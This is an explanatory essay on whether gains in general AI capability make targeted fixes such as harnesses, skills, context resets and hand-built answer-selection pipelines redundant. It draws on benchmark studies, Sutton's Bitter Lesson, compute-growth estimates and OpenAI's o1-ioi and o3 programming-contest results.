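# Do more capable AI models make targeted engineering fixes unnecessary?

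## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end long tasks too early as it neared the limit of how much text it could handle at once. Anthropic's engineers worked around this with software that cleared the model's working text and restarted it from a handover note. When they ran the same software on Claude Opus 4.5, the tendency was gone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes the resets as "dead weight".

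The reset is a targeted fix, meaning engineering for one known weakness of a model or for one kind of task. Other examples are a specially worded prompt, a hand-built procedure for generating many answers and choosing among them, and a separate model for a single job. Some people who build with AI have come to expect that such fixes will not last. They think gains in general capability (how well a model does across many unrelated tasks) improve the weak spots along with everything else, so the idea is sometimes called the "rising tide" effect of scaling. If this holds widely, much AI engineering is useful only for a short time, and most lasting progress comes from whatever makes models better in general.

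*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase differently, for AI that improves gradually on a wide range of work tasks at once rather than jumping ahead on a few. AI could improve this way while every fix kept its value, since a fix can still add to a rising score.

### Models, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that are set during training. In the first and longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers after each prediction. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score. After that the numbers normally stay fixed, and users steer the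 model through its prompt, the text they give it as input. The prompt and everything the model has read or written during a job share a limited space called the context window, which Sonnet 4.5 was running out of.

A model on its own only produces output. To get work done on a computer, it needs a harness, which is the software that builds the prompt, offers the model tools, carries out each tool call, feeds back the result and decides when the work is finished, as *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, as a model plus a harness. The model is the agent's backbone. Engineers can swap the backbone without changing the rest of the software, and much of the useful evidence on the claim comes from such swaps.

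A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right, and the remaining percentage is called the headroom.

"Scaling" originally meant training larger models on more data with more compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The word now also covers longer reinforcement learning and more compute when the model answers. A new release typically changes several of these at once, along with the training data and methods, so comparing last year's model with a more capable one from this year does not show how much of the improvement came from size.

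### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the claim is that later general models without the fix beat earlier models with it, which means the later model has overtaken the fix. The strong form is that the fix is redundant because adding it to the later model brings no improvement. A fix counts as absorbed only when it is both overtaken and redundant.

People often treat evidence for the weak form as proof of the strong one. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested "skills", which are folders of instructions, reference material and scripts that people write for a type of task and that an agent can open when it needs them. In the OpenHands harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini solved 41.4% of the tasks with skills, while the more capable GPT-5.5 solved 51.5% without them. But GPT-5.5 solved 67.3% with the same skills. An engineer who saw only the first two results might have dropped the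 skills, even though they still raised GPT-5.5's score by about 16 percentage points.

A new model also doesn't always outperform an older model that has the fix. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.7% without skills, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, scored 53.1% with them. A new model may even gain nothing from a fix and still score below the old model that had it, perhaps because the new model is worse at something else the tasks require.

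A fix can also do harm. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong AI models write harnesses to help weaker ones answer questions about what the characters in a story know, believe and want. Five builder models each wrote harnesses for two target models, and the researchers tested them on four benchmarks, which gives twenty comparisons per target. The harnesses lowered the score in nine of the twenty comparisons for Gemini-3.5-flash, the stronger target, and in none for GPT-5.4-mini. On Hi-ToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs (what one character thinks another character thinks), Gemini scored 82% without a harness and an average of 77% with one. Although the builders wrote these harnesses for Gemini rather than for an older model, the results show that extra rules can make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

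A fix that has no effect on the score still adds overhead. In a March 2026 post on harnesses for long coding jobs, Anthropic notes that each context reset adds complexity, delay and extra text for the model to process.

### Measuring what a fix is worth

The basic measure is simple:

gain = score with the fix − score without it, on the same model

Holding the model constant separates the value of the fix from the value of a better model. Li and colleagues ran each of their 87 tasks with and without the fix, in fresh copies of the same computing environment, for 18 combinations of model and harness. The average score rose 16.6 points with the fix, from 33.9% to 50.5%.

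Trouble starts when the gain on an old model meets the gain on a new one. Suppose a fix removes a quarter of a model's failures. If the model fails 40% of tasks, the fix brings that down to 30%, a gain of 10 points. If a later model fails only 4%, the same fix brings that down to 3%, a gain of 1 point. The gain has shrunk by nine tenths and the fix works exactly as well as it did before. What has shrunk is the headroom. A falling gain in points therefore does not show absorption by itself, and a better quantity to watch is the share of failures that the fix removes:

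share of failures removed = gain ÷ headroom

| Case | Fails without the fix | Fails with it | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 30% | 10 | 25% |
| Newer model, fix works as well as before | 4% | 3% | 1 | 25% |
| Newer model, fix has lost most of its effect | 4% | 3.8% | 0.2 | 5% |
| Newer model, fix absorbed | 4% | 4% | 0 | 0% |
| Newer model, fix does harm | 4% | 5% | −1 | −25% |

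If the share of failures that a fix removes falls from one model to the next, the newer model needs the fix less, which supports the strong claim. Li and colleagues call this share "normalized gain", a term they take from a 1998 paper by Hake. Ranking models by normalized gain can reverse their ranking by points gained. Skills gave DeepSeek V4 Pro more points than they gave GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness (23.2 against 19.7), but removed a smaller share of its failures (32% against 37%).

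In the harness experiment by Qian and colleagues, the conclusion depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as a share of failures eliminated. On average, the harnesses raised GPT-5.4-mini from 48.8% to 75.0% and Gemini-3.5-flash, the stronger model, from 76.1% to 87.1%. The stronger model gained less than half as many points. But the harnesses eliminated about 51% of the weaker model's failures and 46% of the stronger model's, which might suggest that they helped both models almost equally.

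That conclusion would be wrong, because an average over several benchmarks can hide the differences between them. On BigToM, both models started at about 50%, and the harnesses removed roughly four fifths of each model's failures. Gemini started far ahead on the other three benchmarks. On one of these, the harnesses removed about half of the weaker model's failures but only a little over a third of Gemini's. On the other two, they increased Gemini's failures. Nearly all of Gemini's average gain came from BigToM, the one benchmark where it had no initial lead. The harnesses kept their value where the stronger model still had the weakness and lost most of it elsewhere, which fits the strong claim fairly well.

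Qian and colleagues also find a correlation of 0.75 between gain and headroom across all their comparisons. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because both quantities are calculated from the score without the fix, and no gain can exceed the headroom.

The share, however, becomes erratic when few failures remain. On MuMA-ToM, another of the four benchmarks, Gemini's score fell from 98% to 96% with the harnesses. That loss is only two points, but it doubles the failures, so the share is minus 100%. Near the top of a scale, it makes sense to look at both the point change and the share, and to treat both with caution.

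Headroom limits how much a model can gain, but a model may gain far less than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite failed 84% of the SkillsBench tasks on its own and gained only 4.1 points from skills, the smallest gain of all 18 combinations. It apparently could not make use of the help. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a separate test of skills, found that all models gained a similar amount, between 5.1 and 7.4 points, when the scoring gave credit for partly finished work. Under strict scoring, models with stronger baselines were more likely to turn the guidance into fully correct work.

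Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* gives a sharper example, compaction, in which a model summarises its earlier text so that it can continue a long task. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much compaction the engineers allowed. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Some of that rise must come from the models being better at search in general, but Sonnet's unchanged score suggests that it gained nothing from the extra compaction. The claim is backwards for this kind of fix, because a model has to be good enough before the fix helps.

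Tests can also mislead. When a benchmark is too easy for the best models, scores bunch at the top and any fix seems to lose value as models improve. Wang and Huang saw this when they tested five harnesses on small models. On the largest of these models, two harnesses got perfect scores on the same eight of 18 tasks. They also found the opposite distortion, where one harness required a reply format that none of the small models could reliably produce, and its failure at every size made the differences between harnesses seem to grow. They advise anyone claiming a trend to leave out harnesses that always fail, use tasks that the best model has not mastered, and either compare models within one family or include at least two families at every size.

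Small samples cause a different problem, mostly for claims that skills do harm. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalysed 8,769 public SkillsBench runs, with at most three runs per task in each condition. If a model passes all three runs without the skill, its score cannot improve, and one unlucky failure with the skill looks like a loss of 33 points. Thirteen tasks had lower average scores with skills. None of those losses was distinguishable from chance, though a test with so few runs would miss any real loss of less than about 24 to 30 points on a task.

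Zhang and Long also found that part of the measured gain has little to do with ability. In one task, the agent had to work out a distance from earthquake data, and the grader accepted only the figure from one particular map projection. The skill named that projection, which the task description left out. Three tasks of this type accounted for 17% of the total gain. However capable a model is, it can't reliably guess which projection the test writer had in mind, so a fix that supplies missing information should outlast one that makes up for missing ability.

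### Two routes to absorption

When a developer trains a better model for general reasons, a weakness can disappear along with many others, even though nobody worked on it in particular. This is what the tide metaphor suggests.

The developer can also train the model on the behaviour that the fix supplied. Guo and colleagues call this "internalization" and describe planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors as behaviours that developers increasingly train into models by having them practise in interactive environments. A customer who deletes a piece of harness code sees the same result in either case, but the two cases differ greatly in where the progress came from. Targeted work turned out to be unnecessary in the by-product case, whereas here the developer still did the targeted work, in the model's training instead of in the software around it.

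Outsiders can rarely tell which happened, since the leading developers publish little about their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argue in *Training on the Test Task* (2024) that one family of models may appear better than another because it has had more practice at the kind of task in the benchmark. They offer a partial test, which is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. A newer model's lead probably came from practice if it disappears after this training, and from something more general if it remains. Testers need access to the models' weights or a service for training them further, which rules out many of the most capable systems.

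The context resets illustrate the difficulty. Anthropic reports that the early stopping disappeared with Opus 4.5, which is compatible with either route. The resets were removed, but more general software remained around the model. According to the March post, the new harness ran as one continuous session and used automatic compaction to keep the text within bounds.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

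Historical cases, such as those in Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, cover decades, so they are good evidence on whether general methods overtake specialised ones in the long run. They are weak evidence on whether the old fixes became redundant, because hardly anyone added those fixes to the new systems. They are also prone to selection bias, because fixes that lost make better stories than fixes that stayed in use. Before-and-after comparisons are better controlled. For example, OpenAI tested o1-ioi, a model with a hand-built strategy for programming contests, against its general successor o3. This kind of comparison is direct evidence on the weak claim, but it doesn't settle the strong claim unless someone also runs the successor with the old strategy.

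The best evidence for the strong claim is a controlled experiment that tests an older and a newer model, each with and without the same fix. This gives all four scores needed to apply the definitions. These experiments tend to cover one fix and a handful of models over a year or two, so it is hard to know how far the results generalise.

Comparing scores across many models can show whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. A strong correlation makes the by-product route more plausible, but it could also arise because rich developers train on everything at once, and it cannot show whether any particular fix is still needed. Studies of training efficiency estimate how much of the improvement in models came from more compute and how much from better techniques. They help answer the larger question of where progress comes from, but they mostly cover training techniques,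 not prompts or harnesses.

Developers' own reports are useful because they come from people who keep or delete the code in working products and who sometimes know how the model was trained. But these reports seldom include scores from repeated runs, and a company selling a new model has a reason to mention the workarounds it no longer needs.

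## The argument from cheaper computation, and the historical cases behind it

The best-known reason to expect targeted fixes to become unnecessary comes from Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, and researchers at the companies that build language models now use his essay to judge ideas. Andrej Karpathy writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that they routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will work better as computation grows, without further human effort.

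### Why cheaper computation should favour general methods

Sutton's argument starts from the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A method that looks too expensive today may therefore be affordable in a few years. Researchers tend to plan as if the supply of computation were fixed, in which case one of the few ways to improve a system is to build in what people already know about its domain.

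Sutton argues that systems with built-in knowledge make poor use of extra computation. The knowledge helps at first, but its benefit levels off. Eventually it can hold a system back, because it complicates the program and makes general methods harder to apply. Researchers also have to divide their time between adding knowledge and using more computation, and they can become attached to one approach. Sutton grants that the two need not conflict, but thinks they do in practice.

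Search and learning make good use of extra computation. A search program compares the outcomes of possible sequences of actions, and a faster computer lets it compare more of them. A learning program adjusts itself based on examples or its own trial and error, and a faster computer lets it process more examples or run more trials. Sutton knows of no limit to how far either method can scale.

He concludes that general methods perform best over any period slightly longer than a typical research project. He adds that the world is too complex to write down, so researchers should give machines only the means to make their own discoveries.

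Sutton says that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", so an engineer who has to ship a product in three months could accept his whole argument and still write the fix.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second on 480 purpose-built chips. According to Sutton, this dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had worked on programs that drew on human understanding of the game. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people don't play chess that way.

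But Deep Blue relied on a lot of chess knowledge, judging positions by about 8,000 features. Its designers tried to include every evaluation rule they could find in chess books, along with rules aimed at known weaknesses of computer players. After Kasparov won their first match in 1996, the team raised the number of features from about 6,400 and also made the machine faster, so it is unclear from the 1997 result which change mattered more. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, calls speed "secondary". Although the match is good evidence for large-scale search, it gives little reason to think that chess knowledge had become useless.

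Hsu's article also shows how fast computation was getting cheaper. Each chip in the 1997 machine searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Two years later, Hsu estimated that a redesigned chip made with a newer manufacturing process could search 30 million, and that a single chip made with a still finer process could be faster than the entire 1997 machine.

Go followed the same pattern about 20 years after chess. Researchers had worked hard to avoid search by using human knowledge and special features of the game, and Sutton says all of that effort "proved irrelevant, or worse" once programs could search effectively at scale. Learning mattered more than it had in Deep Blue. A program played against itself to learn a value function, which estimates from a position how the game will end. Sutton later told an interviewer that AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, was largely a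 scaled-up version of TD-Gammon with an innovation in search. TD-Gammon was a much earlier backgammon program that learned by reinforcement.

In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each producing sounds with probabilities estimated from recordings. These statistical systems needed much more computation, and they won. Anna Rogers (2026), a language-technology researcher, repeats a joke credited to Frederick Jelinek that his speech recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on very large datasets, later beat the statistical systems while using even less built-in knowledge and even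 more computation.

Early computer-vision systems looked for edges, "generalized cylinders" (solid shapes made by sweeping a cross-section along an axis) or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of small image patches). Deep networks that learn their own features replaced them. Sutton notes that these networks still contain some human design, mainly convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

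In all four fields, methods that used more computation overtook methods that relied more on human knowledge. Go provides the closest test of whether that knowledge would still have helped the methods that overtook the others. AlphaGo started from records of human games, and its successor AlphaZero, which used none, was stronger. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), concludes that at sufficient scale human games aren't necessarily harmful but no longer help much. However, the two programs also had different network designs, so the lack of human games may not explain the whole difference in strength.

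*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models, criticises both sides of the debate about scale for relying mostly on assertion and isolated demonstrations. It contrasts Sutton's historical argument with a paper by Goyal and Bengio, who hold that reliable generalisation needs built-in assumptions that scale alone does not supply. They list candidate assumptions but do not test whether current systems already have them.

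### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar view two years before Sutton's essay, in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in February 2026 in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Clever techniques and new methods for particular problems matter little, he said, and only a few things matter much. He recalled seven:

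- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
- how long training lasts
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal by reinforcement learning
- two ingredients to do with normalisation and conditioning, which keep the calculations numerically stable as the system grows

Amodei calls his hypothesis "basically the same" as Sutton's, but the two differ. Sutton argues that general methods win because computation keeps getting cheaper, and he names search alongside learning. Amodei lists what a training run needs, whatever its price, and omits search. He also lists data, including its quality, as a separate ingredient. For a language model, that data is mostly text written by people, which Sutton regards as a way of putting human knowledge into a system.

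Amodei also offers a reason why weaknesses should disappear without anyone working on them. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of literary text, and it generalized poorly to other kinds of writing. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, did much better. It could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, a task that Amodei says never appeared in that form in its training data. He expects the same from reinforcement learning as developers extend it from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks.

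Patel pressed Amodei on why companies build practice environments to teach models particular products, such as Slack, if models generalise so well. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said the aim is to gather enough varied practice for the model to generalise, as with text, and not to cover each skill. He gave no measurements of how much of a new model's ability on a given product comes from general practice and how much from practice on that product.

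### How long a fix stays ahead

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how quickly a later model overtakes a fix. Suppose a fix is worth *k* times the compute, so that a model with the fix does as well as an unpatched model trained with *k* times as much. Suppose also that developers increase compute *g*-fold each year. After *t* years an unpatched model has *g*ᵗ times the original compute, and it catches up when *g*ᵗ = *k*:

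t = ln k ÷ ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, compute growth matches the gain from a fix worth a doubling of compute (*k* = 2) in ln 2 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months.

Falling prices explain only a small part of that growth. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver 1.49× more performance per dollar each year, while the cost of training leading models rises 3.5× a year. If spending stayed flat and only prices changed, fixes would last about four times as long:

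| Value of the fix (k) | Time until overtaken, compute growing 5× a year | Time until overtaken, compute growing 1.49× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× compute | 5 months | 21 months |
| 10× compute | 17 months | 5.8 years |
| 100× compute | 2.9 years | 11.5 years |

These figures are rough. Better training methods get more out of each unit of compute, which would shorten the times. New models arrive as separate releases, so in practice an engineer waits for the next one. Some fixes have no *k*, such as the skill that named the map projection in Zhang and Long's earthquake example.

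The formula also doesn't show whether more compute makes a fix redundant. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on a benchmark, so that doubling compute adds about 3 points and a fivefold increase adds about 7. A model that scores 50 today would score 53 with a fix equivalent to doubling its compute. A year later, a model with five times the compute scores 57 without the fix, which already beats the older model with it, but the fix would still raise the new model's score to 60. As long as the fix keeps doubling effective compute, it keeps adding 3 points, at least until the benchmark runs out of headroom. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer who uses the fix stays about five months ahead of a rival with the same compute who doesn't.

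The fix becomes redundant only if *k* falls towards 1 as models grow. Sutton argues that the gains from built-in knowledge level off and that the knowledge then gets in the way, which implies that *k* does fall and may even drop below 1. The strong form of the claim depends on *k* falling, but cheaper computation doesn't establish that it does. That requires evidence about each kind of fix.

His historical cases differ in that they involve two rival systems improving at different rates. Suppose a hand-built system scores 40 and gains 2 points with each tenfold increase in compute, while a learning system scores 20 and gains 10. The 20-point gap shrinks by 8 points each time, so it closes after two and a half tenfold increases. That takes about 3.6 years if compute grows 5× a year and about 14 years at 1.49×. After that, the learning system is the better choice. But an engineer writing a prompt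 or a harness usually doesn't have to choose, because the fix is added to the general model and improves along with it.

### The human design inside general methods

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within weeks in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He points out that people designed convolution to handle objects appearing anywhere in a picture. He thinks making a network learn this would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also design the network, the training procedure and often the chips.

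One of Brooks's examples is close to a targeted fix. An image classifier for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. A person would not make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white, but the colour a camera records varies with the light. An engineer could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or collect a huge set of labelled images from which the network would learn the correction. Brooks thinks the second approach builds in knowledge just as much as the first, and he calls it "sleight of hand" to count it as the machine's own achievement.

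Sutton can accept much of this. His essay mentions convolution, and in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that AI needs "fancy algorithms" as long as they scale with computation. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient network design, likewise argues that scale is necessary but insufficient, contrary to the popular belief that "scale is all you need". But Sutton opposes building the content of a domain into a system in advance. Convolution is a borderline case because it encodes a fact about images, but that fact helps with nearly every image task and leaves the network free to learn the rest.

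Brooks's point about where the work goes is harder to answer, because some fixes become unnecessary only when developers move that work into the model's training. Karpathy observes that people curate the examples used in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and adjust the mixture of reinforcement-learning tasks. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers describes developers choosing training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that developers now use hundreds of examples in place of each rule.

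### Whether money and data will last

Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper. He cited computer architects who thought the time needed to double a single chip's computing capacity was stretching from one year to twenty. But for AI chips, performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Part of that gain comes from chips designed specially for AI, which Brooks would count as another example of human ingenuity. He was right that university departments would be unable to afford to train leading systems.

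High training costs don't necessarily make a fix the better choice for an engineer. The developer pays to train the next model and spreads the cost over many customers, so waiting for it is cheap for the engineer as long as developers keep raising their spending. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending.

Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in compute, but they may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that their duration has grown 1.4× a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Leading developers would reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing replaced that source of growth, growth in compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. It would then match a fix equivalent to doubling compute in six and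 a half months instead of five. The delay would be much longer if spending stopped growing.

Developers may run out of useful human data before they run out of money. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that can still improve a strong model. David Silver, Sutton's former student, worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He and Sutton propose that systems generate their own data by acting and observing the results. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and produced a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software.

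Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also expected a change of direction. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). But Amodei said three months later that training on text was still bringing gains and that reinforcement learning was scaling in the same way.

Overall progress has sped up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. So the shortage of human text has not stopped later models from overtaking earlier ones. But the faster pace began with a change in method, which is evidence against crediting scale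 alone.

### Specialists that learn

The systems that lost out in Sutton's essay mostly relied on hand-written knowledge. Many specialised systems today learn their speciality from data, as when a developer fine-tunes a general model on medical records or legal contracts. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson and distinguishes domain knowledge from domain specialisation. As computation grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from specialising in proteins.

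Sutton's own examples support this distinction. Deep Blue played only chess, AlphaGo played only Go, and the winning speech recognisers only recognised speech. AlphaZero's method worked for several games, but Patel, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord, pointed out to Sutton that its successor MuZero still needed separate training for each one. Sutton replied that nobody had been trying to build a single agent for all the games and that the idea was completely general.

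Even if that is so, his essay is about general methods, while the rising-tide claim is about general models. A learning method that works in every domain could produce a separate specialist model for each one, and all of them would improve as computation got cheaper. The historical cases give little reason to think that one model trained on everything will beat a model that uses the same method but concentrates on a single task. The best argument that it will is Amodei's, that broad training itself improves performance on each task, and this needs evidence from language models.

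### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton does not consider language models the bitter lesson's greatest success, though many people do. In Patel's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he said they clearly use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach that relies on human knowledge and loses. He argues that a model that imitates text has no goal in the world and no way to find out whether what it said was right.

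Patel answers that human text can be a useful starting point even if something better later replaces it, much as fossil fuels powered the economy that went on to build solar panels. AlphaGo began with human games and still became better than any human. Reinforcement learning has produced models that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel argues that this would not have worked on a model never trained on human text. Sutton agrees that starting with human knowledge isn't necessarily harmful, but says that in every past case researchers became attached to it and were outperformed by those who didn't.

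Rogers draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, but people have to write the text that a language model learns from. She thinks better models will always need more human knowledge where that knowledge is part of the subject matter. Karpathy takes a middle position. He calls language models "practically" bitter lesson pilled, at least compared with what came before, and sees Sutton's ideal as worth pursuing, though perhaps unreachable.

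By 2026 Sutton was describing language models as both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they made enormous scaling possible but will, he thinks, reach the limits of the internet. He has a stake in the answer because he co-founded Oak Lab to build systems that learn continually from experience. He told Patel that the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and might not apply to the next 70.

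Sutton's most important disagreement with Amodei is over generalisation. He told Patel that nothing in the standard training algorithm makes a network generalise well, and that the networks that do so generalise well because researchers kept adjusting things until they did. Patel offered models' progress from simple addition to Olympiad problems as a counterexample. Sutton replied that nobody can tell what such a model had already been trained on. If he is right, general improvement rarely removes weaknesses by itself, and most of the fixes that customers discard have been replaced by someone else's targeted work.

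## Specialised systems compared with the general models that followed

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, February 2025) gives an unusually detailed comparison between a specialised system and the general model that came after it. It covers three of the company's systems. o1 was OpenAI's first large reasoning model. For o1-ioi, engineers gave o1 extra training on programming and added a hand-built test-time strategy, a procedure for sampling, checking and choosing answers while the model is in use. The next general model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and had no strategy designed for contests.

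### How o1-ioi chose its answers

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks with easier or harder limits on the input, and contestants keep their best result on each subtask. They may submit up to 50 programs per problem, which the organisers run on hidden tests.

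The limit matters because a language model can write thousands of different programs for one problem, most of them wrong. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) wrote around 100,000 per problem and picked ten, which put it near the middle of the field on the contest website CodeForces. AlphaCode 2 (2023) wrote up to a million and beat 85% of participants, as Samadi, Ficek and colleagues recount in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025). OpenAI's strategy for o1-ioi developed the same idea:

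1. Engineers split each problem into its subtasks and wrote a separate version of the problem for each, leaving out everything about the others.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. It also wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, and collected 256 inputs per subtask.
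4. The system ran all the candidate programs on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster. Correct programs usually agree with each other, while wrong ones tend to go wrong in different ways.
5. It ranked the clusters. A program's score came from a learned scoring function, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests. A cluster's score was the average of its members, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. OpenAI tuned the weights on problems from earlier olympiads.
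6. It submitted up to 50 programs, going round the subtasks from the hardest and taking the best program from the best cluster each time. After solving an easy subtask, it threw out candidates for harder versions that disagreed with the solution on the easy inputs.

Competing live under the students' rules, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 random programs per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem with no selection strategy, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written many good programs that the strategy failed to select. The strategy gained a little over a quarter of the 206 points between random selection and 10,000 submissions.

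### What changed with o3

On CodeForces, which rates competitors by their contest results, OpenAI measured the parts of o1-ioi separately:

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with a filter for the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| Early version of o3, no hand-built strategy | 2724 | 99.8th |

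The filter rejected any program that failed the sample tests supplied with the problem. It added 285 points, more than twice the combined gain from the clustering and ranking used on top of it. o1-ioi could already run its own code while working, so in principle it could have caught these failures itself, but it evidently didn't do so reliably enough.

OpenAI reports that o3 ran its programs on the public tests and revised them when they failed. It also developed a check that nobody had designed for it. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that solved the problem by brute force, trying every possibility. Such a program is too slow to submit, but it is easy to get right and finishes quickly on small inputs. In one example, o3 generated short random strings, ran both programs on them and looked for mismatches. This does much the same job as o1-ioi's generated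 tests, but a correct brute-force program has the advantage of supplying the right answer. Clustering programs by their outputs shows only which ones agree, and many wrong programs can share a mistake.

OpenAI then ran a later version of o3 on the 2024 olympiad problems, which postdated its training data:

| System | How it chose submissions | Limit per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
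| o1-ioi | Hand-built strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection strategy | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Programs with the most computation behind them | 50 | 395.64 |
| o3 | Hand-built strategy | 50 | Not reported |

This is strong evidence for the weak claim. Within months, a general model had overtaken the whole specialised system. With 50 submissions, o3 scored higher than o1-ioi did with 10,000, so even a perfect way of selecting from o1-ioi's programs would not have closed the gap.

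These results don't show whether the hand-built pipeline had become redundant. OpenAI concludes that o3's learned techniques were a "more than adequate replacement" for it, but reports no run of o3 with the pipeline added, so that cell in the table is empty. o3 also had some outside help, because OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. Without a score for 50 randomly chosen programs, it is unclear how much this rule contributed. The brute-force checks look like a by-product of general training, but some of the improvement may have come from targeted practice, since it is unclear how much of o3's additional reinforcement learning used contest problems.

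### Similar machinery on an open-weight model

Samadi and colleagues at Nvidia tested elaborate selection on a model released after OpenAI's report. Their procedure, GenCluster, follows o1-ioi's up to the clustering step. It then runs a tournament in which the language model compares pairs of programs from different clusters and picks the better one in each pair. Each cluster has ten matches, and GenCluster submits programs from the clusters with the most wins.

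The team used gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download, and wrote 5,000 programs per subtask for the 2025 olympiad. Under the usual limit of 50 submissions, the choice of selection method made a large difference:

| Selection method | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314.22 |
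| Tournament, random program represents each cluster | 406.49 |
| Full GenCluster | 446.75 |

With the full procedure, an open-weight model passed the gold threshold of 438.3 for the first time. The procedure recovered almost half the points that random selection missed, much more than o1-ioi's strategy had a year earlier, although on different problems. So this kind of fix still helped a later model.

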